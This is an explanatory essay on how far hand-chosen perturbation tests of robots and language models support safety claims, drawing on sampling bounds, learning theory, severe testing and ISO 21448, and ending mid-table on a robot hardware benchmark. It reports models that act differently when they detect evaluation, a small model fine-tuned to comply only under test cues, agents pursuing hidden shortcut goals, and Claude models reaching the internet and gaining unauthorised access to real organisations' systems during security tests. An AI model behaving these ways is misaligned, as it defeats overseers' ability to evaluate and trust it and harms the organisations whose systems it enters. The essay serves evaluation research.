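# Hand-chosen perturbation tests as evidence that an AI system is safe

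## What a perturbation test is and what safety claims are built on it

A perturbation test measures how an AI system behaves after a tester deliberately changes the conditions it works under. Robot developers change the friction of a floor, the weight of a load or the position of a camera. Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots and coding agents) reword a request or bury it among unrelated sentences. If the system still behaves acceptably, its developers often present the result as evidence that it is safe to use. The strength of that evidence depends on how the system behaves under changes the tester did not choose, including changes nobody thought of, and the test does not measure this directly.

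### Two tests

Suppose a robot pushes a cart across a warehouse floor. Its policy, the learned program that turns its observations into actions, works well on a normal floor with a normal load. A tester halves the floor's friction, runs the robot fifty times and counts the falls, then raises the friction step by step to twice the normal value. The tester then restores the normal friction and does the same with the cart's mass.

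Published tests look much like this. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) describes a test in a physics simulator that varied sliding friction from 0 to 2.0, scaled the masses of the robot and cart each from 0.5 to 1.5, and varied the wheel damping. Each parameter got 50 trials. A policy passed on a parameter if its mean survival rate was at least 30% and its average speed error was at most 0.5. The survival threshold is low enough that a policy could pass even if a great many of its runs failed.

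A language model might refuse to explain how to forge a prescription. To test this, a tester rewords the request ten ways without changing what it asks for and checks whether the model refuses each version. The tester then adds one irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather, to the original wording and checks again.

Rewording takes more care than friction does, because a rewrite that changes the meaning tests something else. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what language models choose to protect first, used a second model to rewrite each of 285 prompts once. It then checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task, read as natural English and really differed in wording. A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. To account for this, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form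 Sensitivity* (2026) gave the model the original wording repeatedly and counted how often the safety verdict flipped.

A *perturbation family* is a set of changes to a system's conditions that differ only in a setting the designer controls, such as friction varied from half to twice its normal level. Changes in mass are another family, and rewordings are a third. *APEX* (2026), a paper on precise robot manipulation, uses the term in this sense for two sweeps of seven values each, one of joint friction and one of the motor's inertia, with the other quantity held constant.

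The *severity level* is how far a perturbation departs from the normal condition, on a scale the designer sets. Friction already has a scale, but for rewording the designer has to invent one, such as the number of words replaced or clauses moved, or do without.

A *shift* is any difference between the conditions of testing or training and those of use, whether or not anyone planned for it, whereas a perturbation is a change that a tester makes.

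### The inference from a pass

Suppose a developer has tested eleven families, A to K, and the system has passed them all. The reasoning from there to safety usually runs like this:

1. The system behaved acceptably across families A to K.
2. So the system is robust.
3. So the system will behave acceptably in use.

The problem is that "robust" can mean two things here. If it means "robust to A to K", line 2 adds little to line 1, provided the tester ran enough trials at closely spaced levels, but line 3 no longer follows, because the system may also encounter L and M in use. If it means "robust to whatever the system encounters in use", line 3 follows well enough, but line 2 lacks support. **Moving from "robust to A to K" to "robust" in this second sense needs a further argument**, because the step does not follow by logic alone.

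A developer might argue that A to K already contain every change that matters in use. Or they might argue that the policy copes with low friction because it detects slipping and corrects for it, and that it would detect slipping on a wet ramp too. These are factual claims about the world the system will enter and about how the system works, and a list of passes does not establish either.

Researchers often decline to generalize beyond what they tested. *APEX* claims robustness only to "the tested perturbations", in one task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* warns that its check "does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect". People tend to make that generalization later, when they have to decide whether to release a product.

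### Four classes of shift

Whether passing the tests is evidence of how a system will behave under a given shift depends on where that shift lies relative to the tests. The four possibilities are shown here for the cart-pushing robot and the model that refuses to help with forgery.

| Class of shift | Where it lies | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-range | Inside the tested settings | A floor with 1.3 times the normal friction | A user's phrasing that closely resembles one of the ten rewrites |
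| Out-of-range | Same family, beyond the tested settings | Spilled oil that cuts friction to a tenth of normal | Three pages of irrelevant text in place of one sentence |
| Combined | Several tested families at once | A double load on a slippery floor | A reworded request with an irrelevant sentence added |
| Outside-family | A kind of change that no tested family contains | A smear on the camera lens | The same request inside a file that the model opens during another job |

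Combined shifts should have their own row because a system that passes a test of each shift separately may still fail when the shifts occur together. The robot may stop a heavy cart on a dry floor and a light cart on a slippery one, but fail to stop a heavy cart on a slippery floor.

Some tests vary several parameters at once. In the cart-pushing test, the tester swept one parameter while the others kept varying at random, whereas *APEX* swept one parameter and held the other fixed. The same real-world event could therefore be a combined shift for one test and an in-range shift for the other.

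A safety claim based on a perturbation test depends on the range tested, which may differ from the range used in training. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) tests a robot that pushes parts into fixtures, using friction values beyond those in training and a condition that applies all the shifts together. Passing these tests gives some evidence of how the policy handles conditions new to it, but only conditions the tester had already thought of.

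The limits of a family are harder to define for language. "Rewording" could mean anything an English speaker might say with the same intent, or only the output of one program with one set of instructions. On the broad reading, nearly any odd phrasing is in-range, so a failure on it looks like bad luck. The same phrasing is outside-family on the narrow reading, which means the test did not cover it. The narrow reading is safer because a family contains only what the test procedure could have produced, however broad its name.

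### What a pass is supposed to support

People use passes to support claims of quite different strength. The weakest is that the system still performs its task under perturbation, for example that the cart still arrives or the answers are still right. A common measure is *success retention*, the success rate under perturbation divided by the success rate without it. A robot that succeeds in 90% of normal runs and 72% of slippery ones has a retention of 0.8. Averages like this can hide inconsistent behavior, such as answers that change with the wording, so *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting a strict score next to the average accuracy over paraphrases.

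A stronger claim is that the system always stays within a safety limit, for example that a robot never presses harder than a set force or that a coding agent never deletes files without permission. An average result is the wrong summary for this claim, because a single breach in a thousand runs may injure somebody. Good task performance doesn't show that the limit holds either, since a robot can fit every part and still press too hard each time. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* treats performance and the policy's response to a force limit as "distinct properties".

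The strongest claim is that the model has no harmful disposition, such as a tendency to deceive its users or to undermine the people overseeing it. This claim is about what produces the model's behaviour, and it covers circumstances that have never arisen, so good behaviour in a test supports it only indirectly. A model may behave well because it has no such tendency, because nothing in the test brought the tendency out, or because it recognised that it was being tested, which is known as *evaluation awareness*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls for developers to quantify how much this awareness affects behaviour.

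### A claim about cars

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), addresses the gap between tested and untested conditions. It deals with vehicles in which nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The standard calls the circumstance that leads to the mistake a *triggering condition*.

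The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. The 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* labels known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios Area 3, and covers the evaluation of each in its own chapter. Validas' *What Is ISO 21448?* explains that a scenario is "unknown" if nobody considered it during design. Once such a scenario is discovered, the maker has to update the cars to handle it.

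The safety claim then has two halves. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from an automotive standards association, the developer must prove that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios, and that the likelihood of meeting further, unknown and unsafe ones is sufficiently low. Tests chosen by hand speak to the first half. The second is a claim about frequency, and it needs another sort of evidence. ISO gives the example of an endurance run of so many hours without hazardous behaviour, with traffic statistics as one possible source for the acceptable accident rate. (The example leaves the number of hours as a letter.)

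This argument addresses the gap differently from the two above. The developer only has to claim that the cases the tests miss are rare, not that the tests cover every case or that one mechanism handles them all.

"Unknown" and "outside-family" mean different things. A developer can know that it snows and still have no snow test, in which case snow is known and outside-family. A hazard nobody suspected may also sit inside the tested range, at a friction value between two that the tester tried.

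### A claim about language models

For language models, the corresponding document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its testing. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts on aims or tendencies its developers did not want. Part of the evidence for this rating is an automated behavioural audit.

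The audit starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. In each of about 4,100 sessions, an investigator model receives a description and plays it out with the model under test. The investigator can write the standing instructions, pose as the user, invent tool results and restart the conversation. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as fraud, flattery and false claims to have finished a task. Unlike ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, the audit includes some scenarios in which users want help doing harm.

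These scenarios vary in far more than one setting, so they are less controlled than a friction sweep, but the inference from them takes the same form. Anthropic writes that "full coverage is impossible" and lists areas the audit covers thinly, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English. It also aimed the scenarios at situations it thought revealing or dangerous, so they do not mirror ordinary use. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they do not show how often a model misbehaves in real conversations.

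Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the company had broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. This moves situations from unknown to known, as the car standard specifies.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the most open claim that a harmful disposition is absent. It states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and gives four supports, one of which is the company's alignment assessment. The other three concern experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes, and the way these particular models were trained. For misalignment that depends on context, the report makes the more cautious claim that the expected harm is low.

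The caution seems right, because almost any long list of scenarios should reveal a tendency that appears nearly everywhere, but it will miss one that needs a particular circumstance unless that circumstance is on the list or the investigator model happens to create it.

### Three sources of evidence

The friction sweep and the ten rewordings are *designed stress tests*, which measure behaviour across one or more perturbation families fixed in advance. Their main advantage is that the tester knows what changed and can repeat the change.

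In *adversarial search*, a program or a person uses the system's own responses to look for inputs or conditions that make it fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) distinguishes paraphrases that follow a predefined strategy from paraphrases sought out because they expose a weakness. For robots, *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a search that concentrates its trials near the boundary between success and failure. Every search has a *search space*, the set of inputs or conditions it can try. For one of the robot arms in *ROBOGATE*, the space had five dimensions, including the object's mass and the number of obstacles. It did not include lighting, so the search could not find a failure caused by bad lighting. Anthropic's audit falls between hand-chosen tests and adversarial search, because people fixed most of the scenarios beforehand but the investigator model adapts as it goes.

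A *failure record* documents a failure outside planned testing conditions, such as a crash report, a recall or an incident report. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Records like this can reveal a kind of shift that no tester had listed. Calculating a failure rate also requires the *exposure*, which is the number of miles, hours or conversations that the failure count covers. For many systems, nobody outside the company has that number.

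## What follows, and what does not, from passing a fixed set of perturbations

Suppose we had a proof that the cart-pushing robot falls in at most 2% of runs at every friction value from half to twice normal. This worst-case guarantee over a set of environments is stronger than anything a finite number of trials could establish. But it doesn't limit how often the robot falls at 0.4 times normal friction. A robot that falls in 2% of runs within that range, and in every run below it, satisfies the guarantee.

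Few people expect a real robot to behave like this, because a slightly different floor usually changes what happens only slightly. But that expectation is a separate assumption about the robot and the world, a *continuity* assumption, which testers have to add to their results. They also need it within the tested range, because a sweep of seven friction values doesn't test the values in between.

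### How far a pass carries to a nearby environment

Suppose the same policy runs in two environments, one tested and one new. At each step the policy observes the current state and acts, and the environment moves to a next state, partly by chance. The *total variation distance* between the environments is the most that the probability of any event, such as the left foot slipping, can differ between them at that step. Suppose this distance is never more than e when both environments start the step in the same state and the policy takes the same action. We want to know how much the chance of failure can differ between them over a run of H steps.

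Imagine running both environments side by side from the same starting state, letting them share their random draws as far as possible.

1. While both runs are in the same state, the policy faces the same situation in each, so it can take the same action in each.
2. The two next states then agree with probability at least 1 − e.
3. So the runs stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H.
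4. If they stay together, either both fail or neither does. The two failure probabilities therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)^H.
5. That quantity is never more than H × e, because the chance of separating at some point is at most the sum of the chances at each step.

With H = 220 and e = 0.001, the simple bound H × e is 0.22, and the exact expression in line 4 gives 0.198. A robot that receives twenty commands a second takes 220 steps in eleven seconds. If it fails in 2% of runs in the tested environment, the exact expression guarantees only that it fails in less than 22% of runs in the new one, even though the environments differ by at most 0.001 at each step. To guarantee an increase of at most one percentage point, e would have to be below about 1 in 22,000.

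Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, get the same compounding by tracking how much probability the two environments still share after each step. They also give an example showing that any better bound needs more information about the environments than e alone. In one environment the robot stays upright forever. In the other, each step has a chance e of tipping it over permanently, so after 220 steps it is down with probability exactly 0.198. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that people who train policies in learned simulators have to look for improvement in how they train the simulator, since the analysis cannot be tightened further.

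A developer rarely knows e, because it describes an environment nobody has tested and perhaps nobody has imagined. Total variation is also a crude measure of physical changes. In a simulator without noise, a small change in friction might make the robot's foot land a millimetre further along every time. The outcomes before and after the change are each certain but different, so the total variation distance between them is one, and the bound becomes useless even though nothing important has changed.

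*On Training in Imagination* (2026) instead measures distance between states, assuming that small differences in state lead to proportionally limited differences in the next state and in the policy's action. Its result requires a strict condition, that the product of three quantities is below one: how much the environment stretches differences, one plus how sharply the policy reacts to them, and the discount factor (the weight by which future rewards shrink at each step). With a discount factor of 0.99 and an environment that neither stretches nor shrinks differences, the policy's action may change by only about a hundredth as much as the state does. A balancing robot has to react far more than that, so the result covers it only if the environment itself damps disturbances.

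Some robotics research states the continuity assumption explicitly. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) first bounds the failure rate in a simulator from the number of failures in n runs, then allows for a maximum gap, α, between simulator and reality. The bound follows statistically from the runs, but α has to come from another source. If a developer sets α at 0.05 when the real gap is 0.3, no amount of simulation will reveal the mistake.

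Even this is optimistic for a shift outside the family. A smear on the lens is a different kind of change from a slightly more extreme friction value. It alters the images the policy receives at every step. Because e has to include differences in what the policy observes, it may be close to one, in which case the bound permits any failure rate.

### If the families were a random sample

A different argument treats the tested families as a sample of the shifts the system will meet, and does not assume that untested conditions resemble tested ones. Suppose a share p of all those shifts would break the system, and a tester draws K of them independently and at random. The system passes every one with probability (1 − p)^K. If the system passes them all, the tester rules out every value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining value, 1 − 0.05^(1/K), is the 95% upper bound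 on p.

| Families drawn and passed | Upper bound on the share of shifts that break the system |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

When a system passes all K families, the bound is close to 3/K for large K. The 95% means that the method gives too low a bound at most one time in twenty, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of being safe. One failure among eleven families raises the bound from 24% to 36%. A developer who then retrains on the failing family and passes at the second attempt can't claim the 24% bound, because the retrained system was trained on one of the eleven.

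Running more episodes doesn't help much, because K counts families. Five thousand clean runs on a slippery floor show that this floor breaks the robot less than about 0.06% of the time. That is useful to know, but every run tests the same shift, so the runs provide little evidence about how the robot handles other shifts.

Running more episodes within each family of perturbations barely improves the estimate of the average failure rate across shifts. Suppose that average is 10%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between shifts. A tester who draws eleven families and runs 50 episodes in each will estimate the average with a standard error of 6.1 points. Running 5,000 episodes in each, a hundred times as many, reduces the error only to 6.0 points.

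Learning theory also distinguishes the number of training environments from the number of samples in each. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) sets a separate minimum for each quantity. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, finds that adding environments reduces the number of samples needed per environment, but only down to a minimum. Zheng's bound on error in new environments also has a term for the average distance between the training environments and the new ones. Collecting more samples doesn't reduce that term, and adding training environments reduces it only if they are closer to the new ones.

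Real test suites don't meet the condition of random drawing. Nobody has a list of all the shifts a warehouse robot will encounter to draw from, and it isn't clear how to count them. A wet floor could be one shift, or water, oil and soap could be three. Designers choose the shifts instead, and they tend to choose changes that a simulator has a setting for, such as friction, which is a single number in a physics engine. A torn plastic wrapper caught in a wheel is harder to include because no single number describes it. Many developers also train with *domain randomization*, which varies chosen settings at random in simulation, and then test on the same settings, so a pass mostly confirms that the training worked on what it covered.

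One team's choices are also likely to share gaps. If nobody on the team thought about the camera, all eleven families may leave it unchanged, and eleven passes may then provide about as much information as three independent draws. For K = 3, the bound is 63%.

The bias can also run the other way, because a system that passes scenarios chosen to be harder than ordinary use, like those in Anthropic's audit, may be safer than the formula suggests. This applies only to the kinds of danger the designers had in mind. A developer could get closer to random sampling by drawing conditions from logs of real use, although logs contain only what has already happened.

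Even with perfect sampling, the result would measure the share of *kinds* of shift that break the system, not how often it fails in use. A system that breaks under 5% of kinds might fail once in ten years or all winter, depending on how common those kinds are. Estimates from accumulated use, such as failures per mile or per hour, measure that frequency directly but have other problems.

### How many environments a learner needs

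The formula for K families assumes that the developer fixed the system before anyone drew the tests. In practice, developers train on varied conditions and keep the version that performs best on them, so the system may fit those particular conditions. *Domain generalization*, the branch of learning theory that covers this case, studies how many environments, or "domains", a system must be trained on before it performs well in new ones.

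Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that domains are independent draws from one population and that some available predictor does reasonably well on all of them. After n training domains, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which the learned predictor's error exceeds a chosen threshold is at most of order (d log² n + log(1/δ))/n. Here d is the largest number of domains for which, however one divides them into two groups, some available predictor does well on the first group and badly on the second. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general.

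The K-family bound is almost the same expression without d, since log(1/δ) is about 3 when δ is 0.05. So the d term accounts for having picked the system to suit the environments. If, for illustration, we set the unknown constant to one and drop the log² n factor, 59 domains and d = 10 give a bound of about 22%, compared with 5% for a fresh test on 59 random families.

Dwork and colleagues also show how selecting by average performance can lead to the wrong system. One predictor errs 30% of the time in every domain, and another is perfect in half of the domains and errs 50% of the time in the rest. Training on pooled data selects the second because its average error is 25%, even though it does worse than the first in half of the domains. A developer who compares robots by mean success across families will make the same choice.

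More detailed models of how environments differ can require many more environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) models each example as having some features whose relation to the right answer is the same everywhere, and other, environmental features whose relation to it varies from place to place. A picking robot, for example, might recognise a part by its shape, which is always reliable, or by the colour of the tray it usually comes in. The paper studies a training method designed to find the stable features, given unlimited data from every training environment. In the linear case, the method succeeds if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, the learned predictor relies on environmental features, and a predictor that uses only those features can beat the ideal one on the training environments.

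The result is worse for non-linear systems. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is nearly identical to the ideal one across the training environments but has almost zero accuracy when the environmental correlations reverse. Tests drawn from the training environments would rarely distinguish the two.

The number of environments required depends on the method as well as the problem. Under a variant of the same model, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that two standard methods need a number of environments proportional to the number of misleading features, while their own method needs a number proportional only to its logarithm. For a thousand such features, leaving constants aside, that means roughly a thousand environments for the standard methods and roughly ten for theirs. With any of these methods, a developer would need to know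 roughly how many misleading features there are, and nobody knows this for a robot that works from camera images or for a language model.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate model of what causes what in its environment. The better the agent does, the more accurate the model must be. If this result applied to a real test suite, passing the suite would be evidence about how the system works, which could support predictions about shifts outside the suite.

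Eleven sweeps of fifty trials fall far short of the theorem's conditions, however. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the proof recovers the agent's causal model by mixing pairs of interventions and finding exactly where the agent's best action switches. This assumes unlimited exact queries and a known goal. The paper asks mathematicians to work out how many ordinary, noisy experiments would be enough. The theorem also covers only the variables that the shifts act on, so an agent could have an excellent causal model of friction and mass and none of lens smears.

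### When another pass adds support

The sampling argument counts every family equally, which can't be right. A twelfth test that moves the camera should count for more than one that tries a twelfth friction value, because moving the camera could have revealed more.

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) says that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is *severe*. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, Mayo (2004) says there is good reason to think an error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it but did not.

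How severe a test is depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the robot pushes its cart fifty times at half the normal friction and never falls. One claim is that it falls in fewer than 10% of such runs. If that were false, the probability of fifty clean runs would be at most about 0.5%, so the claim has passed a severe test. Another claim is that the robot steers by looking at the cart, and not by a yellow stripe on the test floor. If it steered by the stripe instead, it would still have passed, because the stripe was there in all fifty runs, so those runs hardly test this claim.

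The threshold for passing also matters. The cart-pushing test counts 30% survival as a pass, so it can't be a severe test of the claim that the robot nearly always stays up. How the developer selected the perturbation families matters too. If a company tries twenty and publishes only the eleven it passed, every published result will be a pass however the system behaves.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Jonah Schupbach asks what makes a set of tests diverse enough to be worth having. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. The grains' unusual shape might have caused the motion, so he tried other pollens, and they jiggled too. A vital force in living matter might have caused it, so he tried powdered minerals, which also jiggled. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting,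 and eventually concluded that the motion came from the liquid itself.

On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support when it could have revealed a rival explanation that the earlier tests had not ruled out. The second pollen experiment was valuable because it could have come out differently if the shape of the first pollen were the explanation. Schupbach uses the close similarity of these experiments to argue against the common view that diverse evidence means statistically independent evidence. If n tests each mislead independently with probability p, they all mislead with probability p^n, which soon becomes tiny as n grows. But two pollen experiments use the same water, microscope and method, so they can easily mislead together.

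Schupbach shows that eliminating a rival explanation helps more if the rival was plausible at the outset and accounted well for the earlier results. In the simplest case, the gain depends on the rival's initial probability multiplied by the probability it gave to those results. A rival is hardly worth testing if it was far-fetched or if the earlier results had already made it improbable.

The language model that refuses to help with forgery may have passed the ten tests because it recognises what the user wants. It may instead be matching particular phrases, though passing ten rewordings is fairly good evidence against that. A third possibility is that it checks what the user types but not what it reads in files. Putting the request in a file can test this explanation, but an eleventh rewording can't. The file test would therefore add more diversity than another rewording, even if it repeated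 the original request word for word.

### The same point in numbers

The *likelihood ratio* of a pass is the probability of a pass if the system has a certain defect, divided by the probability of a pass if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds that the defect is there by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden defect, which is odds of 1 to 9. The test suite catches 20% of such defects, and a sound system always passes. A defective system would pass with probability 0.8, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 and a pass lowers the odds to 0.8 to 9. The chance of a defect falls only from 10% to 8.2%, even if the tests took months of work.

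A second suite that catches the same 20% of defects adds nothing, because a defective system that passed the first suite is certain to pass the second, and the likelihood ratio is one. If the second suite catches 20% independently of the first, the chance that the system is defective falls from 8.2% to 6.6%. It takes eleven such independent suites to get below 1%. A single second suite designed to expose nine in ten of the defects that the first one missed would bring the chance down to 0.9%. This is Schupbach's point again, and it suggests that testers should try to rule out the remaining explanations for a pass before they add more tests.

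A pass is even weaker evidence if the suite sometimes fails sound systems. If a sound system passes only 90% of the time, because of noise or a bad scoring rule, one pass lowers the probability that the system is unsound only from 10% to 9.0%.

Mayo objects to measuring severity by a likelihood ratio at all, because the ratio compares a claim with only one rival and there may be others. If the claim is that 90% of swans are white and the rival is that all swans are black, one white swan makes the ratio infinite in favour of the claim but does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90% rather than 50%. Similarly, passing a perturbation test may be strong evidence against "the model matches phrases" but leave "the model understands the request" poorly tested.

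The example above gets around this by grouping all hidden defects together, but then the 20% is hard to defend because it is an average over every kind of defect, weighted by probability, including kinds nobody has thought of. A developer could plant defects and count how many the suite catches. But these would all be defects somebody had thought of, and a suite written by the same people is likely to do unusually well on them.

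### Systems that behave differently outside the tests

For some defects the catch rate is zero. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) turns this into a theorem about language models, based on three assumptions. The first is that the tester observes a limited set of interactions. The second is that a model's behaviour may depend on cues that accompany testing. The third is that there are two possible models, one of which might be safe everywhere, that behave identically in every interaction the tester can observe and differently elsewhere.

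Any test result depends only on what happens in the tested interactions. The two models behave identically there, so every possible set of results is as probable for one as for the other, and no rule for interpreting the results can tell them apart. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly one, however many tests of that kind the tester runs.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent crossing a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava, a second just follows guardrails, and a third tries to save steps, taking the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. All three can look the same in the test layouts. The second agent is fragile and the third has a different aim, so a developer would want to fix them in different ways.

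Using only ordinary fine-tuning, Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation and to act differently in equivalent contexts without them. Such models can therefore exist and are easy to make on purpose, but this result doesn't show that they arise when nobody is trying to make one.

Santos-Grueiro bounds the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use by how much information its inputs carry about which of the two it is in. In a simple version, if the best guesser, seeing everything the model sees, could tell tests from use only 55% of the time, then no action can be more than ten percentage points more probable in one than in the other. This continuity bound for language models gives developers a reason to make tests realistic. But the guesser may use any difference, including harmless ones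 such as topic or length, and most test suites would be much easier to spot than in this example.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyzes the case where the condition that triggers misbehavior occurs in testing, but rarely. If it has frequency ε, then m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. Suppose a model misbehaves in one test situation in 10,000. A suite of 4,100 sessions, the size of Anthropic's audit, would miss the condition 66% of the time if each session were an independent draw. A 95% chance of encountering it at least once would take about 30,000 sessions. Yet the condition may be common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

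The indistinguishability theorem is easy to overstate, because its third assumption nearly contains its conclusion. If two systems agree on everything tested, testing can't separate them. Similarly, no finite set of calculations can rule out an error by a pocket calculator on some untested pair of numbers. People trust calculators because nobody can think of a plausible way to build one that passes the tests and then fails on 4,817 × 263. The conclusion to draw from a pass therefore depends on how probable the conditional system was before the tests. If it was a thousand times less probable than the consistent one, it is still a thousand times less probable after passing, and that may be good enough. Santos-Grueiro accepts this, and limits the result to cases where no inductive bias or other constraint fixes behaviour outside the tests.

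Simplicity is one reason to think a conditional system improbable. A model that behaves one way in tests and another way elsewhere needs a way to tell the two apart and a second pattern of behaviour to switch to. If training favours simpler solutions, it should tend to produce a model that behaves well everywhere. This argument seems convincing for elaborate conditions, such as waiting for a particular date, but it is much weaker for shortcuts, because the shortcut is often the simpler solution. Following blue guardrails is easier than recognising lava, and in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the predictor that uses only environmental features can fit the training environments better than the ideal predictor does.

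Training history is another source of evidence. A developer who knows what a system was rewarded for, and in what order, can try to infer what it learned to pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for predicting an agent's preferences. It represents them by a few hidden variables and simulates how each training stage would shift those variables, starting each stage where the last one ended. If a method like this proved reliable for large models, it would support claims about untested conditions in a way that more tests of the same kind can't.

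But training can leave the question open too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both throughout training. An agent would have received the same rewards whichever goal it learned, so we can't tell which one it learned from the rewards alone. The guardrail example is such a case if the guardrails were present in training as well as in the tests.

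The remaining option is to examine a system's internal activity. Two systems that behave identically in tests may compute their answers differently, and a *probe*, a small program that reads this activity, might detect the difference. Srivastava calculates that estimating the risk in use to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 62,000 samples if the probe is right 90% of the time both when the bad condition is active and when it isn't. Behavioural testing has no comparable guarantee in the worst case. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Srivastava allows samples from real use for probing but not for behavioural testing. It also assumes that someone already has a probe for the right condition.

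*Position* (2026), a defence of behavioural testing, grants that studying a system's mechanisms can support strong claims about causes inside it, but adds that such findings are difficult to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. For example, a researcher might identify exactly which internal signal makes a model refuse a forgery request and still not know whether a request inside a file, or in Welsh, would trigger that signal.

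## Controlled stress tests of robots

Robotics has some of the best-controlled stress tests, because a simulator lets the tester change one thing and keep everything else the same. Many of these tests build on LIBERO, a set of forty simulated household jobs such as "put the wine bottle on the rack". They evaluate *vision-language-action models*, which control a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The best models finish well over 90% of the jobs in normal conditions. They do much worse when conditions change, but how much worse depends a good deal on how the tester makes the change.

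### How a test is built

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, studied changes to the robot's own hardware. Someone bumps a camera, the calibration drifts, or the pads on the gripper wear down. Each comparison in their benchmark works like this:

1. Take one LIBERO task and one of its 50 fixed starting positions. The instruction, the objects and the program that checks for success stay the same throughout.
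2. Run the policy on normal hardware.
3. Change one hardware factor, for example by twisting the main camera 10 degrees, and run the policy again from the same start without telling it about the change.
4. Repeat this for every task, start and severity level, and compare the success rates.

Because the runs are matched, a hard task lowers both success rates, so its difficulty isn't mistaken for the effect of a bad camera. A file also specifies every perturbation in advance, so all the models face the same perturbations in the same directions.

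The benchmark has eleven hardware factors, each with five severity levels. Across LIBERO's four groups of tasks, these make 210 conditions. Nine models each ran up to 500 episodes per condition, for a total of 881,500 episodes.

A failure counts against the policy only if the task was still possible. To check this for a miscalibrated arm, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the commands corrected for the fault, and the replays succeeded about as often as on a normal arm. For the camera tests, they checked whether the relevant objects stayed in view. In about 5% of episodes, at least one never appeared, which is too few to explain the worst results. With the camera moved 35 degrees around the workspace, the open model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of runs on one group of tasks, although no object was hidden in any of those runs.

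### What hardware changes do

Eight of the nine models ran all four groups of tasks. Together they succeeded in 93.2% of normal runs, and in 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% of runs at the five perturbation levels, from mildest to harshest. A developer who tested only the mildest level could therefore report that the models retained 98% of their normal success rate, while one who tested only the harshest would report 55%. Cui and colleagues do not claim that even the mild levels match the drift of real robots, so the results don't show which figure matters in a real workshop.

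The factors also differ greatly. This table averages their published results over the five levels:

| Hardware factor | Mildest to harshest change | Average success of eight models | Worst and best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera moved | 5 to 50 degrees around the workspace | 51% | 12%, 79% |
| Main camera twisted | 2 to 25 degrees | 61% | 25%, 87% |
| Control rate | 5 to 100 commands a second (normally 20) | 63% | 42%, 85% |
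| Robot's base moved | 1 to 15 cm, 2 to 25 degrees | 66% | 52%, 86% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | Commands rotated by 2 to 25 degrees | 68% | 46%, 97% |
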